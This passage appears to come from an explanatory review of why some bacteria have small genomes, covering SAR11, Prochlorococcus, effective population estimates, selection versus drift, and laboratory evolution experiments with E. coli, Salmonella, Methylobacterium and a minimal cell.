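Selection can remove a regulatory system even if it's occasionally valuable. Suppose the system lowers reproduction by ten parts in a million per generation and helps only once in 10,000 generations, or about every 55 years at *P. ubique*'s rate of division. If cells without it leave 5% fewer descendants on that occasion, lacking it lowers reproduction by an average of five parts in a million per generation. That is half the reduction caused by keeping it, so selection would favour losing it.

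### When conditions change

Cell-cycle control genes coordinate DNA copying with cell division. In *Cell cycle dysregulation of globally important SAR11 bacteria resulting from environmental perturbation*, Cheng, Thrash and colleagues (2026) analysed 470 SAR11 genomes and found that key genes of this kind were widely absent. Even a small genome might be expected to keep most of its cell-cycle control genes, because their number falls slowly as genomes shrink.

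The team then grew SAR11 bacteria under different conditions. In nutrient-poor water, the cells had a normal cycle. When the researchers added nutrients, changed the carbon source or exposed the cells to temperature stress, growth suffered and some cells had extra chromosomes. Repeated sampling showed that these cells had kept copying their DNA but failed to divide.

The abnormal cells often swelled and eventually died, according to USC Dornsife's account of the research, *One of Earth's most abundant organisms is surprisingly fragile*. Population growth therefore slowed even when food was plentiful. Thrash suggests this is why SAR11 declines late in a phytoplankton bloom, when dissolved organic matter increases, and says the bacteria "may have evolved themselves into a bit of a trap".

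An earlier experiment, reported in *Co-culture and biogeography of Prochlorococcus and SAR11* (2019), found signs of the same problem. SAR11 grew faster when grown with *Prochlorococcus*. After the *Prochlorococcus* stopped growing, the amount of DNA per SAR11 cell appeared to rise, and then SAR11 numbers fell rapidly.

The experiments clearly show that DNA copying and cell division stop being coordinated under stress. It is reasonable to infer that the missing genes are the cause, but the molecular mechanism is still unknown. Despite this weakness, SAR11 is the most abundant group of bacteria in the ocean, presumably because stable, nutrient-poor water is so common there.

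### Functions that neighbours supply

Some of the lost genes performed functions that the cells still need. Sunlight acting on dissolved organic matter produces hydrogen peroxide, which damages cells. Many bacteria destroy it with the enzyme catalase-peroxidase, encoded by the gene *katG*. Morris, Lenski and Zinser (2012) report in *The Black Queen Hypothesis* that no sequenced *Prochlorococcus* genome has *katG*, although most genomes of its close relative *Synechococcus* do.

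*Prochlorococcus* survives because other microbes remove hydrogen peroxide from the water. For *Dependence of the Cyanobacterium Prochlorococcus on Hydrogen Peroxide Scavenging Microbes for Growth* (2011), Morris, Johnson and colleagues collected surface water at 11 places in the Atlantic and Pacific and filtered out the microbes. After a day in sunlight, peroxide in the filtered water had risen from about 0.1 to an average of 0.8 micromoles per litre, enough to kill laboratory cultures of *Prochlorococcus*. The level didn't change in water kept dark.

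The team also grew small numbers of *Prochlorococcus* in seawater that contained some peroxide. The cells grew poorly alone but well alongside *Alteromonas*, a bacterium that breaks peroxide down. They also grew well in water where *Alteromonas* had lived for a day before the researchers filtered it out. When the researchers put the peroxide back, the benefit disappeared, so *Alteromonas* can't be helping only by releasing some nutrient.

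The Black Queen hypothesis is a proposed explanation for how such dependence evolves. It is named after the queen of spades in the card game Hearts, which players try to avoid taking but somebody has to end up with. It applies to a function that uses a cell's resources, that the community needs, and that is "leaky", meaning that the cell can't keep the whole benefit to itself. Peroxide, for example, passes through cell membranes about as easily as water does, so a cell that destroys the peroxide inside itself also lowers the level in the water around it, which benefits its neighbours.

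The saving from losing the gene is

*B* = (*Q*A − *Q*M) / *Q*A

where *Q*A is the amount of a scarce nutrient in a cell with the gene, and *Q*M is the amount in a mutant without it. The *katG* enzyme contains a lot of iron, and a *Prochlorococcus* cell needs about 0.2% less iron without it. Morris and colleagues calculate that a mutant with this advantage could grow from one cell to 99% of a worldwide population of 10²⁵ in less than 125 years. That assumes a well-mixed ocean and leaves out chance. By the earlier rule that a helpful mutation has about a 2*s* chance of fixation, more than 99% of such mutants would die out first.

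The cost of losing the gene depends on how much help is available. If a cell can't grow at all without the function, the simplest version of the model gives

*C* = (*k*M − *k*) / *k*M

where *k*M is the rate of peroxide removal that allows full growth, and *k* is the rate the mutant gets from its own remaining activity and its neighbours. Selection favours the loss only if *B* is greater than *C*. With a saving of 0.2%, the mutant must get at least 99.8% of the removal it needs. In this model a small saving can eliminate a vital gene, but only if the neighbours already do almost all the work.

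The loss also limits itself, because peroxide rises as more cells drop the function, until any further loss would do a cell more harm than good. The mutant and its ancestor can coexist if they are the only ones present, but the mutant can replace its ancestor completely if unrelated species remove enough peroxide. The cells that still remove peroxide do so to protect themselves, so they don't have to gain anything from helping others.

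Even a competitor can partly protect *Prochlorococcus* from peroxide. In *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress*, Calfee, Bowden and Zinser (2025) added peroxide in steps over a day to imitate its build-up in sunlight. More than 99.9% of *Prochlorococcus* cells died when they were alone. About 90% died when grown with the competitor *Synechococcus*, and the peroxide caused no deaths when they were grown with *Alteromonas*. *Alteromonas* gave better protection partly because its cells were more numerous in these cultures.

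These experiments establish that *Prochlorococcus* depends on its neighbours today, but not that their help originally allowed the gene to disappear. The earliest branches of *Prochlorococcus* live in deeper water, where the 2011 team found peroxide levels too low to detect. The gene might have become useless there, before later lineages moved up into sunlit water and came to depend on their neighbours.

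The hypothesis also doesn't explain most of what SAR11 has lost. Giovannoni and colleagues point out that many of the losses in *P. ubique* affect regulation and the ability to cope with different conditions. Neighbouring cells can't coordinate a cell's DNA copying with its division, although they can remove peroxide from the water around it.

### Small genomes and a large gene pool

Each SAR11 cell has few genes, and some of those genes differ from cell to cell. In *Extensive paralogism in the environmental pangenome*, Molina-Pardines, Haro-Moreno and colleagues (2025) studied the species-like group of SAR11 that dominates the Mediterranean. They combined the genomes of single cells with long stretches of DNA from seawater. Their reference genome had 1.29 million base pairs and 1,357 genes, of which 1,099 belonged to a core that most cells in the group probably share. The other 258 were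 flexible, meaning they vary between cells.

Across the whole group, the team counted about 3,300 different genes, of which a single cell carries only about 40%. The real total is probably much higher, because one long region of the genome, which builds part of the cell's outer surface, varies so much that the team could recover it from only a few cells. Earlier work suggested that a single Mediterranean population might contain nearly 400 versions of this region.

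Almost 96% of the flexible sequences belonged to families with several related versions, compared with 8.5% in the core. Genes for taking up nutrients and building the cell surface were especially common. Molina-Pardines and colleagues suggest that different versions suit different nutrients, so the population as a whole can use more kinds of food than any one cell can. Viruses may help maintain the variety in surface genes. Many viruses recognise their hosts by the cell surface, so they can attack a type more easily when it becomes common, which stops any single type from taking over.

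Only some of this variety is in regular use. In seawater samples from around the world, an average of 14% of the flexible genes were present in the DNA, and only about 4% were active.

Selection can therefore shrink each cell's genome without emptying the shared pool of genes. A SAR11 lineage that loses a gene may later regain a version of it from a neighbour, while *Buchnera*, isolated inside an aphid, has little chance of doing so. SAR11 bacteria in the Mediterranean, where phosphate is scarce, have acquired genes for using phosphonates, another source of phosphorus.

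## Selection or drift: tests across microbial genomes

Biologists attribute the small genomes of SAR11 and *Prochlorococcus* to selection largely because these bacteria are so abundant. If large populations cause small genomes, species with larger effective populations should tend to have less DNA. Most measurements in bacteria so far suggest that they tend to have more.

### What drift did to insect bacteria

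The smallest genomes belong to bacteria that live inside insects, where effective populations are usually small. Dufresne and colleagues estimate that *Buchnera* has lost about 77% of its reconstructed ancestor's genome, while one *Prochlorococcus* strain has lost about 31%. Kogay, Karamycheva and colleagues (2025) point out in *The heterogeneous selection landscape of genome evolution in prokaryotes* that some symbionts have fewer than 200 genes.

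Drift and deletion bias can take a genome this far partly because of Muller's ratchet. In a small population, the cells with the fewest harmful mutations may leave no descendants by chance. Bacteria as isolated as *Buchnera* can't replace a damaged gene with a neighbour's copy, so the damage remains unless a rare mutation exactly reverses it, and harmful mutations accumulate.

The damage can also speed up. Zhang and colleagues describe a proposal that *Buchnera* lost some of its DNA repair genes through drift and that its DNA then shifted toward A-T pairs. A-T-rich DNA contains long runs of a single base, where small insertions and deletions are common and often ruin a gene.

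*Prochlorococcus* strains with small genomes also have the A-T shift and lack the repair genes, so neither trait can be used to distinguish selection from drift. The main reason for treating the ocean bacteria differently was their abundance, but Luo (2024) argues in *How Big Is Big?* that biologists had no good basis for inferring huge effective populations from huge cell counts.

### Measuring an effective population

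For bacteria, the standard estimate of *Ne* comes from

π = 2 × *Ne* × μ

where π is the chance that two randomly chosen cells differ at a neutral site, and μ is the mutation rate per site per generation. In an idealised population, two random cells had their last common ancestor about *Ne* generations ago on average. Both lines of descent have collected mutations since then, which is why the formula contains a 2.

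To measure the mutation rate, μ, researchers start many separate lines from one cell. They keep selection weak by repeatedly restarting each line from a single colony, which grew from a single cell. They then sequence the genomes and count the mutations. Most ocean bacteria with small genomes don't form colonies in a dish, so this method rarely works for them.

In 2022, researchers in Xiamen and Hong Kong reported that they had managed it with *Prochlorococcus*, by growing the cells in a soft gel with *Alteromonas* to remove peroxide. The experiment lasted 1,065 days. Of 150 lines, 141 survived, each after about 1,258 cell divisions, and the team sequenced all of them. In 100 lines, the same gene had mutated in ways that helped the cells survive in the gel, so selection had not been entirely absent. The team therefore based its estimate on the other 41 lines, which had 30 single-base changes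 between them in a genome of about 1.66 million sites:

μ = 30 / (41 × 1,258 × 1,660,000) ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The team estimated π from natural *Prochlorococcus* genomes, using only positions in genes where any of the four bases gives the same amino acid. Two cells from the same population differed at 0.4% to 1.7% of these sites. A π of 1.3%, for example, gives an *Ne* of about 19 million.

The estimate of *Ne* depends heavily on which cells count as one population. If a sample mixes two populations that no longer exchange DNA, π includes all the differences accumulated since they separated, and *Ne* comes out too high. The team used a program that looks for recently exchanged DNA, and it divided 418 genomes into 255 populations. Only four had enough members for a good estimate, and their average *Ne* was 16.8 million. An earlier estimate of about a billion used a similar mutation rate but treated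 the whole branch as one population.

There are about 3 × 10²⁷ *Prochlorococcus* cells in the ocean, more than 10²⁰ times the measured *Ne*. This exaggerates the gap, because the count covers every population while the *Ne* describes a typical one. *Factors driving effective population size and pan-genome evolution in bacteria* suggests that a single *Prochlorococcus* population may have more than 10¹³ cells, still about 600,000 times its *Ne*. The 2022 team attributes this gap to *Prochlorococcus* cells exchanging DNA so rarely that a beneficial mutation spreads through the population with its whole genome, wiping out the diversity.

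### Smaller genomes in smaller populations

Some ocean bacteria with larger genomes than *Prochlorococcus* also have larger effective populations, even though they are less abundant. Zhang and colleagues cite an *Ne* of 185 million for a species of *Ruegeria* and between 112 and 221 million for three species of *Vibrio*, roughly ten times the figure for *Prochlorococcus*.

These bacteria are only distantly related to *Prochlorococcus*, so the difference might have nothing to do with genome size. *A neutral process of genome reduction in marine bacterioplankton* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compares four more closely related bacteria, all members of the Roseobacter group. This group makes up as much as 20% of bacterial cells in coastal waters and about 5% in the open ocean. All four are common in surface seawater, and the one with the smallest genome belongs to a branch called CHUG.

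| Species or branch | Genome (million base pairs) | Mutations per billion sites per division | *Ne* (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHUG | 2.6 | 0.79 | 18 |
| *Sulfitobacter pontiacus* | 3.5 | 0.36 | 40 |
| *Dinoroseobacter shibae* | 4.4 | 0.18 | 74 |
| *Ruegeria pomeroyi* | 4.6 | 0.14 | 151 |

Wang and colleagues reasoned that if streamlining had shrunk these genomes, the species with less DNA should have the larger *Ne*. They found the reverse and concluded that drift was the ultimate cause.

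With only four species, the link between genome size and *Ne* narrowly missed statistical significance in an ordinary analysis (p = 0.057) and narrowly reached it once the team allowed for how closely the species are related (p = 0.044). The *Ne* estimate for *D. shibae* rests on two distinct genomes, and the estimates for the two CHUG populations differ more than threefold. When the team added its new measurements to a wider set of bacteria and archaea, most of them not marine, *Ne* again rose with genome size.

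Wang and colleagues say their results are not enough to reject streamlining. Several of the species often live alongside phytoplankton, where food is richer than in the surrounding water. Selection for a smaller genome should be strongest in the nutrient-starved centres of the great ocean basins, so the decisive comparison would use the bacteria that dominate there.

The table also shows mutation rates falling as *Ne* rises. A common explanation is that selection improves the accuracy of DNA copying only until further improvements are too small for selection to act on, a point reached sooner in smaller populations. A higher mutation rate could then help shrink the genome, because genes of little value break faster than selection can remove the broken copies. *Faster rates of evolution are linked to tiny genomes, study finds*, an account from the Japanese research institute OIST, says that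 biologists had overlooked mutation rate as a cause of genome reduction. Mutation rate can't be the only cause in the ocean, because *Prochlorococcus* has a smaller genome than CHUG but less than half its mutation rate.

### Whether 17 million is small

An *Ne* of 17 million is low for such an abundant organism, but selection can still act on small differences in fitness. In the earlier worked example, which used this *Ne* and the same *Prochlorococcus* strain's genome size, selection could favour deleting 1,000 base pairs of unused DNA. Caceres and colleagues estimate that when phosphorus is scarce, selection could favour deleting even a single base pair. Drift would matter mainly for genes whose net benefit is below about 6 parts in 100 million per generation.

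Streamlining therefore requires *Ne* times *s* to be large enough. The species with the smaller genome doesn't need to have the larger *Ne*, although Wang and colleagues assume it does. *s* varies far more than *Ne*. Among the phytoplankton that Caceres and colleagues studied, *s* for the same deletion varied about a millionfold, but *Ne* only about a hundredfold. A small cell in nutrient-poor water could face stronger pressure to lose DNA than a larger cell with ten times its *Ne*.

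*R. pomeroyi* has one of the larger genomes, at 4.6 million base pairs, even though its *Ne* of 151 million should make selection very good at removing useless DNA. The genome has probably stayed this large because most of its DNA is useful where *R. pomeroyi* lives.

In *How does evolution work in superabundant microbes?*, Filatov and Kirkpatrick (2024) doubt the low estimates of *Ne*. They point out that half a litre of seawater can hold as many cells as the estimated *Ne* of some of these species, and they find it hard to believe that a species living throughout the oceans ever crashed to around ten million cells. They think the true *Ne* may be so large that almost no mutation is neutral. Selection would then quickly remove nearly every variant, including changes that leave the protein the same. This would keep diversity low, so an *Ne* calculated from it would be far too small.

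Some evidence counts against this. If selection acted on such tiny differences, cells should use certain ways of encoding each amino acid much more often than others. Filatov and Kirkpatrick report that phytoplankton don't show a very strong bias of this kind, and call this surprising. Their argument also works best where cells exchange DNA often enough for selection to act on each mutation separately. This seems to be true of the abundant alga *Emiliania huxleyi*, but much less so of *Prochlorococcus*.

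They propose testing this directly by collecting DNA from the same waters over several years and tracking how common each variant is. Drift changes the frequencies at random, while selection pushes them steadily in one direction. The size of the random changes would give the current *Ne* without assuming anything about neutral sites. When they wrote, nobody had tried this with a free-living marine microbe.

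### The population that lost the genes

Even a perfect measurement of *Ne* today would be weak evidence about why *Prochlorococcus* lost its genes. Neutral diversity reflects roughly the past 2 × *Ne* generations, which for *Prochlorococcus* is about 90,000 years at one division a day. Zhang and colleagues date its main gene losses to the Snowball Earth, when ice covered most of the planet, about 720 to 635 million years ago. *Prochlorococcus* now lives only in warm and temperate seas and rarely grows below 10°C. It may have survived the ice in small refuges, such as channels of brine in sea ice.

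To estimate *Ne* at that time, Zhang and colleagues compared two kinds of protein-changing mutation. A radical change replaces an amino acid with a chemically different one and usually does more harm than a conservative change, which substitutes a similar one. On the branch where the genome shrank, radical changes were unusually common relative to conservative ones. The team then simulated populations of cells that grew, divided, mutated and exchanged DNA over more than 300 million years. In the simulations, radical changes became relatively more common only when *Ne* fell to somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000, or lower, which is in the range for bacteria that live inside hosts. The family tree also suggests that the lineage gained almost no genes during this period, as expected if the survivors were cut off from one another.

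With an *Ne* of 100,000, drift could have removed many genes of small benefit, and selection for saving energy would have had little effect on unused DNA. Using the worked example's figures, *Ne* times *s* for deleting 1,000 unexpressed base pairs falls from 39 to 0.23, but for a useless gene that makes a lot of protein, it would still be about 70. So even during the crash, selection could have shut down the useless genes that used the most energy.

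*Strong Genome-Wide Selection Early in the Evolution of Prochlorococcus* examined the same branch and reached the opposite conclusion. It reconstructed a common ancestor of *Prochlorococcus* and *Synechococcus* with 2,028 genes, of which the *Prochlorococcus* strains with the smallest genomes have lost around 600. It measured the strength of selection with the ratio *dN*/*dS*. Here *dN* is the rate at which protein-changing mutations become fixed, per site where such a mutation is possible, and *dS* is the corresponding rate for silent mutations, which leave the protein the same. If silent mutations are neutral, a ratio of 1 means that protein-changing mutations become fixed as often as neutral ones. A ratio of 0.1 means that selection has removed about 90% of them, as long as few were beneficial.

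On the branch where most of the genes were lost, the ratio was 0.001, compared with 0.08 in the rest of *Prochlorococcus* and 0.227 in *Synechococcus*. According to the paper, this is a sign of very strong selection in a fast-growing population, which removed genes of little value because losing them saved nutrients.

A ratio of 0.001 is hard to trust on a branch this old. Over hundreds of millions of years, the same silent site can mutate repeatedly, and later changes hide earlier ones. This makes *dS* difficult to estimate, which is why Kogay and colleagues used only closely related genomes. Zhang and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it doesn't use silent mutations. However, its simulation assumes a rule for how much harm each amino acid change does, and the lineage's shift toward A-T pairs could itself have altered the mix of radical and conservative changes. The evidence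 for drift is somewhat better, but it still relies on inference because nobody can sample the population.

Drift may have shrunk the *Prochlorococcus* genome, and selection may now be keeping it small. Zhang and colleagues accept that a small genome probably helps the bacterium in nutrient-poor water, and they expect selection to oppose any large expansion.

They also caution against applying their result to SAR11, which exchanges DNA far more. In some SAR11 populations, exchanged DNA has introduced about 60 times as many base changes as mutation has, compared with one to three times as many in *Prochlorococcus*. Frequent exchange makes selection more effective because a useful mutation can spread without the harmful ones beside it. Among marine bacteria with small genomes, Luo highlights the *Ne* of only *Prochlorococcus* and CHUG, so SAR11, the standard example of streamlining, has not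 yet been tested in the same way. Independent measurements would also help, since Luo is an author of the *Prochlorococcus* measurement, the Roseobacter comparison and the Snowball Earth simulation.

### Selection and genome size in 791 groups

Kogay and colleagues looked for a general pattern in 791 groups of closely related genomes ranging in size from 0.11 to 12 million base pairs. Of the groups, 772 were from bacteria and 19 were from archaea, single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria but form a separate major branch of life.

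They estimated *dN*/*dS* for each gene in each group. A simple average would have been misleading, because some genes tolerate very little change in any species, and different groups have different genes. So they split each value into parts:

log(*dN*/*dS*) = *F* + *R* + *e*

*F* depends on the group, *R* depends on the gene, and *e* is whatever *F* and *R* don't explain. A low *F* means that selection against protein changes is strong in that group, regardless of which genes it has.

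They then ranked the groups by strength of selection and by genome size and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are exactly reversed. Across the bacteria the correlation was 0.28, so stronger selection tended to go with larger genomes. Across the archaea it was −0.82, so stronger selection tended to go with smaller genomes, as streamlining predicts.

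The bacterial trend is weak. A rank correlation of 0.28 means that one ranking accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other (0.28 squared). The correlation also differs between groups. It was 0.38 in Pseudomonadota, the large group that includes both *E. coli* and SAR11, and −0.33 in the order Bacillales, while several other major groups had no clear trend. Among the bacteria with the largest genomes, selection stopped getting stronger with genome size and sometimes got weaker.

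Kogay and colleagues explain the positive trend by selection for functional diversification. Bacteria often pick up genes from other species. Where conditions vary, a new gene may let a cell use another food or survive another threat, and effective selection will keep it even if the benefit is small. Strong selection can therefore make genomes grow. The team suggests this favours large genomes in generalists, which live in complex environments and have many sources of new genes. Specialists in stable, poor or extreme habitats, including most archaea, would gain less from new genes and more from a small genome.

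The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Selection was stronger in groups with a higher ratio of gene gains to losses, as the explanation predicts, but the correlation was only 0.21. That ratio had no clear relationship with genome size, although one might expect lineages that gain more genes than they lose to evolve larger genomes.

Bobay and Ochman favour drift with deletion bias, which also predicts the positive trend because it shrinks bacterial genomes most where selection is weak. In both explanations, selection preserves useful genes in large populations. They differ on whether the trend comes mainly from gene loss in small populations or from gene gain in large ones. The 791 groups include insect symbionts with tiny genomes, so it would help to know how much of the trend remains without them.

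The archaeal correlation is much stronger but is based on only 19 groups. To test whether such a small sample could produce it by chance, Kogay and colleagues drew 19 bacterial groups at random 10,000 times. The most negative correlation they got was −0.69, so chance in sampling is unlikely to explain the archaeal result. But the calculation treats the 19 groups as independent, and related archaea may have inherited both their genome size and their way of life from a common ancestor.

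A correlation also can't show that strong selection caused the small genomes. *dN*/*dS* depends on both *Ne* and how harmful protein changes are. Many archaea live in very hot places, where proteins have to be unusually stable and changing an amino acid may do more harm. Since microbes from hot places also tend to have small genomes, heat could produce the archaeal pattern without any selection for saving DNA.

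## Laboratory evolution: which genes are lost, and whether loss pays

Natural genomes don't show for certain why genes were lost, partly because nobody can observe the ancestors. In the laboratory, researchers can start with a known genome, wait for genes to disappear, and then delete the same genes from a fresh copy of the ancestor to test whether the loss helps. This test matters most when several lineages lose the same gene. The review *Copy-number changes in evolution* points out that the loss may have helped all of them, or they may all have stopped needing the gene.

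### An RNA that only had to be copied

One of the earliest experiments of this kind used no cells. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, worked with Qβ, an RNA virus that infects bacteria. An enzyme called a replicase copies its RNA. They mixed purified replicase, the chemical units of RNA and some viral RNA in a tube. After 20 minutes they moved about a twelfth of the mixture to a fresh tube with more enzyme and units, repeating this for a total of 74 transfers. Along the way they cut the wait to five minutes, which favoured molecules that the enzyme could copy quickly.

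In nature the virus needs genes for its coat and for part of the replicase. In the tube the experimenters supplied the replicase, so the RNA needed only the sequences that the replicase recognises. After the fourth transfer, the RNA produced could no longer infect bacteria. By the end the RNA had lost 83% of its length, and the number of molecules grew 15 times as fast.

The shorter length explains only part of the speed. A molecule with 17% of the original length should take about a sixth of the time to copy. But the total mass of RNA also grew 2.6 times as fast, so the replicase was making new molecules roughly 15 times as fast. Mills and colleagues infer that the RNA had also become better at interacting with the replicase. The replicase can't complete copies of random fragments of the viral RNA, so selection must have kept the parts it needs to do so.

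The burden of storing genes can therefore be enough on its own to strip them from a genome. The RNA made no protein in the tube, so its genes added no burden through their activity, and a molecule's success depended on how quickly the enzyme copied it. In a cell, copying accounts for a small part of the resources a gene uses, and selection can act on much more than copying speed.

### Twelve losses of the same genes

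In Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment, 12 populations of *E. coli* grew on glucose. Within 2,000 generations, all 12 had lost the ability to use ribose, another sugar. The mutants that researchers examined had lost some or all of their ribose genes. Selection seems a likely explanation for the same loss in all 12 populations, but an unusually high rate of this deletion could also produce it.

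Loss of the ribose genes arises unusually often because a mobile stretch of DNA sits next to them. If a new copy of it jumps into those genes, the two copies can recombine, which cuts out everything between them. About one cell in 20,000 lost the ability to use ribose in each generation.

Researchers also grew seven of the mutants in competition with their ancestor and found that losing the ribose genes made them 1% to 2% fitter. To check that no other mutation was responsible, they put working copies back into two of the mutants and deleted the genes from another strain by a different method. In every case, cells without the genes did better on glucose.

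By a rough calculation, a mutation rate of one in 20,000 would alone have removed the ability from only about 10% of cells in 2,000 generations. If the mutants also had a 1% advantage per generation, they would have reached 99% of the population in about 1,000 generations. At a mutation rate of one in 100 million, they would have needed about 1,800 generations with the same advantage, and another mutation with a larger benefit could easily have taken over first. So selection explains why the mutants took over, and the high mutation rate helps explain why it happened so quickly in all 12 populations.

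### Large deletions in *Salmonella* and *Methylobacterium*

Researchers noticed the ribose genes because every population lost them. In *Selection-Driven Gene Loss in Bacteria*, Koskiniemi, Sun and colleagues (2012) studied how often a deletion helps when it hasn't been chosen for being helpful. They inserted a marker at 11 places in the chromosome of *Salmonella enterica* and collected cells that had lost it along with some of the surrounding DNA. These deletions removed between 2,000 and 67,000 base pairs. Deletions were over 200 times as common in some regions as in others, even after the team adjusted for how much DNA each region could do without.

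The team measured the growth of 55 mutants, five from each of 11 places on the chromosome. Fifteen grew faster than their parent in at least one of two media, a rich broth and a sparser medium, but only three grew faster in both. The length of a deletion didn't predict its effect, but mutants with deletions in the same place tended to grow alike. The 55 mutants are therefore closer to 11 independent tests, and deletions helped at three of the 11 places. The sample includes only deletions a cell can survive, so removing a random piece of the chromosome would help less often than this.

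Koskiniemi and colleagues then grew six populations of ordinary *Salmonella* in rich broth for 1,000 generations. They rebuilt six of the resulting deletions individually in the unevolved strain. Two raised fitness, by 4.7% and 3.2%, and the other four had no effect or lowered it. The team thinks those four helped in combination with other mutations. The four deletions might instead have spread only because they occurred in the same genome as a helpful mutation.

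The deletion that gave the 3.2% gain removed just 54 base pairs from *fliG*, a gene the flagellum needs to work, and the mutant couldn't swim. Koskiniemi and colleagues calculate that running the flagella takes about 4.5% of the cell's energy, which is close to the measured gain. Swimming helps little in a shaken flask of broth, where food is everywhere.

Lee and Marx (2012), in *Repeated, Selection-Driven Genome Reduction of Accessory Genes in Experimental Populations*, found much larger losses. They grew 32 populations of *Methylobacterium extorquens*, from a group of bacteria common on leaves, for 1,500 generations. They fed each population methanol, succinate, both together, or the two in alternation. In 80% of the populations, cells lost DNA from the same region of a megaplasmid, a large DNA molecule separate from the main chromosome. The biggest deletion removed 641,000 base pairs,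 over 9% of the genome.

To test whether this region is simply prone to deletions, Lee and Marx also kept ten lines that they restarted from a single cell at each transfer, which makes selection very weak. After 1,500 generations, none had the common deletions. When the team engineered deletions in the ancestor, all but one raised fitness in the conditions where similar deletions had evolved, by up to 15%.

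Lee and Marx concluded that the cells benefited mainly from losing particular genes rather than from having less DNA, although they couldn't tell which genes. Two engineered deletions of about 300,000 base pairs each had quite different effects, and one of them had much the same effect as a deletion twice as long. The cells may have benefited from losing duplicate genes. Of 159 megaplasmid genes with a counterpart on the main chromosome, 113 were in the region that cells often lost.

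Cells without the largest region were slower to switch from succinate to methanol, did worse when food ran out, and were more sensitive to an antibiotic and to arsenate. They had also lost some genes for colonising leaves and two sigma factors, a kind of regulator that SAR11 has very few of. Cells rarely need any of these abilities in a flask with one or two foods and a constant temperature.

Which genes disappear also depends on which deletions happen to occur. In *Methylobacterium*, more than 91% of the deletions came from recombination between matching sequences. In *Exploring the fitness benefits of genome reduction in Escherichia coli*, researchers repeatedly generated random deletions and kept the fittest cells, yet they found only 12 different deletions in 60 sequenced genomes. Some of the deleted DNA, such as dormant viruses that can cut themselves out of the chromosome, is unusually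 easy to lose. A gene may therefore survive for a long time simply because no mutation removes it cleanly.

### Nutrients that a cell no longer has to make

Bacteria in nutrient-rich surroundings often lack genes for making nutrients they can take in. In *Less is more*, D'Souza, Waschina and colleagues (2014) studied this with 20 mutants of *E. coli* and the soil bacterium *Acinetobacter baylyi*, each unable to make a particular amino acid, vitamin or building block of DNA. When they supplied the missing nutrient and grew each mutant alongside the normal strain, nearly all the mutants had an advantage of around 13%. The size of the advantage depended on how much of the nutrient was available.

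A 13% advantage is far more than a cell would normally gain by not making one protein. The mutants also save the energy and material that would have gone into the nutrient, but this can't fully explain the advantage. Deleting different genes from the same pathway had different effects, even though any complete break in the pathway should stop production.

In *Experimental Evolution of Metabolic Dependency in Bacteria*, D'Souza and Kost (2016) let such mutants arise by themselves. They kept eight populations of *E. coli* in a medium with 20 amino acids and eight in a medium with none, and moved 1,000 cells to fresh medium each day. After 2,000 generations, six of the eight populations with amino acids included cells that had lost the ability to make some of them. These cells needed ten amino acids on average, and a few needed all 20. They outcompeted the original strain when amino acids were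 present but lost to it without them.

However, the dependent cells stayed rare. At the end, they made up 0.6% to 7.5% of the populations where the team found them, and in one population they had fallen from 5.7% to undetectable in 500 generations. A mutant with a steady 13% advantage over all its neighbours would go from 1% to 99% of a population in about 70 generations. The dependent cells probably didn't have that advantage over their neighbours, because D'Souza and Kost measured it against the ancestor. Cells that could still make every amino acid had been improving too, so a mutant that beat the ancestor didn't necessarily beat its contemporaries.

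Dependent cells also appeared in three of the eight populations that received no amino acids, where they reached 1% to 2% of the population. They couldn't grow alone in that medium, but they grew well beside the independent cells they had evolved with. The independent cells were feeding them, as in the Black Queen hypothesis.

### Genomes that engineers cut

Competition removes most damaging deletions before they can spread through a population. Engineers who delete DNA don't have this filter, and their results vary widely. In *Emergent properties of reduced-genome Escherichia coli* (2006), researchers removed up to 15% of the genome, carefully choosing genes and mobile DNA that seemed unnecessary. The cells still grew well and had unexpected advantages for laboratory work, such as taking up foreign DNA more easily.

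Another team removed up to 20% of the *E. coli* genome, with much worse results. They deleted regions that bacteria have repeatedly acquired from other lineages in nature. The genes in these regions turned out to help cells use certain nutrients, survive stress and build new cells efficiently. Removing them lowered fitness even in ordinary laboratory conditions and set off a general stress response. The team found no benefit from copying less DNA and concluded that selection for saving resources on DNA copying is unlikely to have shaped small genomes.

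Gifford, Suárez and Barrick (2024), in *Evolution recovers the fitness of Acinetobacter baylyi strains with large deletions*, examined what happens after large deletions damage a bacterium. They started with six strains, each missing 17 to 47 genes. Removing blocks of genes without considering their function can easily weaken a cell, and these strains were on average 17% less fit than their parent in rich broth and 10% less fit in a sparser medium. The worst had lost nearly half its fitness. By contrast, mutants in the earlier experiments with the same species gained fitness by losing a single gene whose product was available around them.

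The strains evolved for about 300 generations. In rich broth, their fitness rose by 7.9% on average, less than half the initial loss. The unreduced parent barely changed there, so most of this gain probably came from repairing the effects of the deletions. In the sparser medium, the strains gained 18.5%, but the parent also gained around 13%, so much of the improvement may have been adaptation to the medium. One strain did not improve in rich broth and another did not improve in the sparser medium, despite large initial losses.

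Recovery usually took only one or two mutations. Some were specific to a deletion, but many affected regulators that control large numbers of genes, so one mutation could adjust much of the cell.

The most drastic reduction produced JCVI-syn3B, a minimal cell with a synthetic genome. Its designers cut a 901-gene version of the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides* to 493 genes, the smallest genome of any organism that grows in pure laboratory culture. In *Evolution of a minimal cell*, Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues (2023) found that the cut had reduced fitness by 53%. They grew four populations of the minimal cell and four of the larger one for 2,000 generations, or about 300 days. By then the minimal cell was as fit as the larger cell had been at the start. It had adapted 39% faster than the larger cell, but the larger cell had also been evolving.

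Both kinds of cell benefited from a mutation that shortened *ftsZ*, a gene involved in cell division, even though the designers had kept the gene because it helped the cells grow stably. When the team put such a mutation into the unevolved strains, it raised fitness by 25% in the larger cell and 14% in the minimal one.

The larger cell began with 408 genes that engineers had shown a cell could survive without. Over 2,000 generations, the team found only 11 deletions in its DNA. Most were one to three base pairs long, and the largest was about 7,000. The genome therefore moved little towards the minimal one. This is understandable, because a gene can be very useful for growth even if a cell can survive without it, and losing these 408 genes had greatly reduced the cell's fitness.

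### Seventeen years on an electrode

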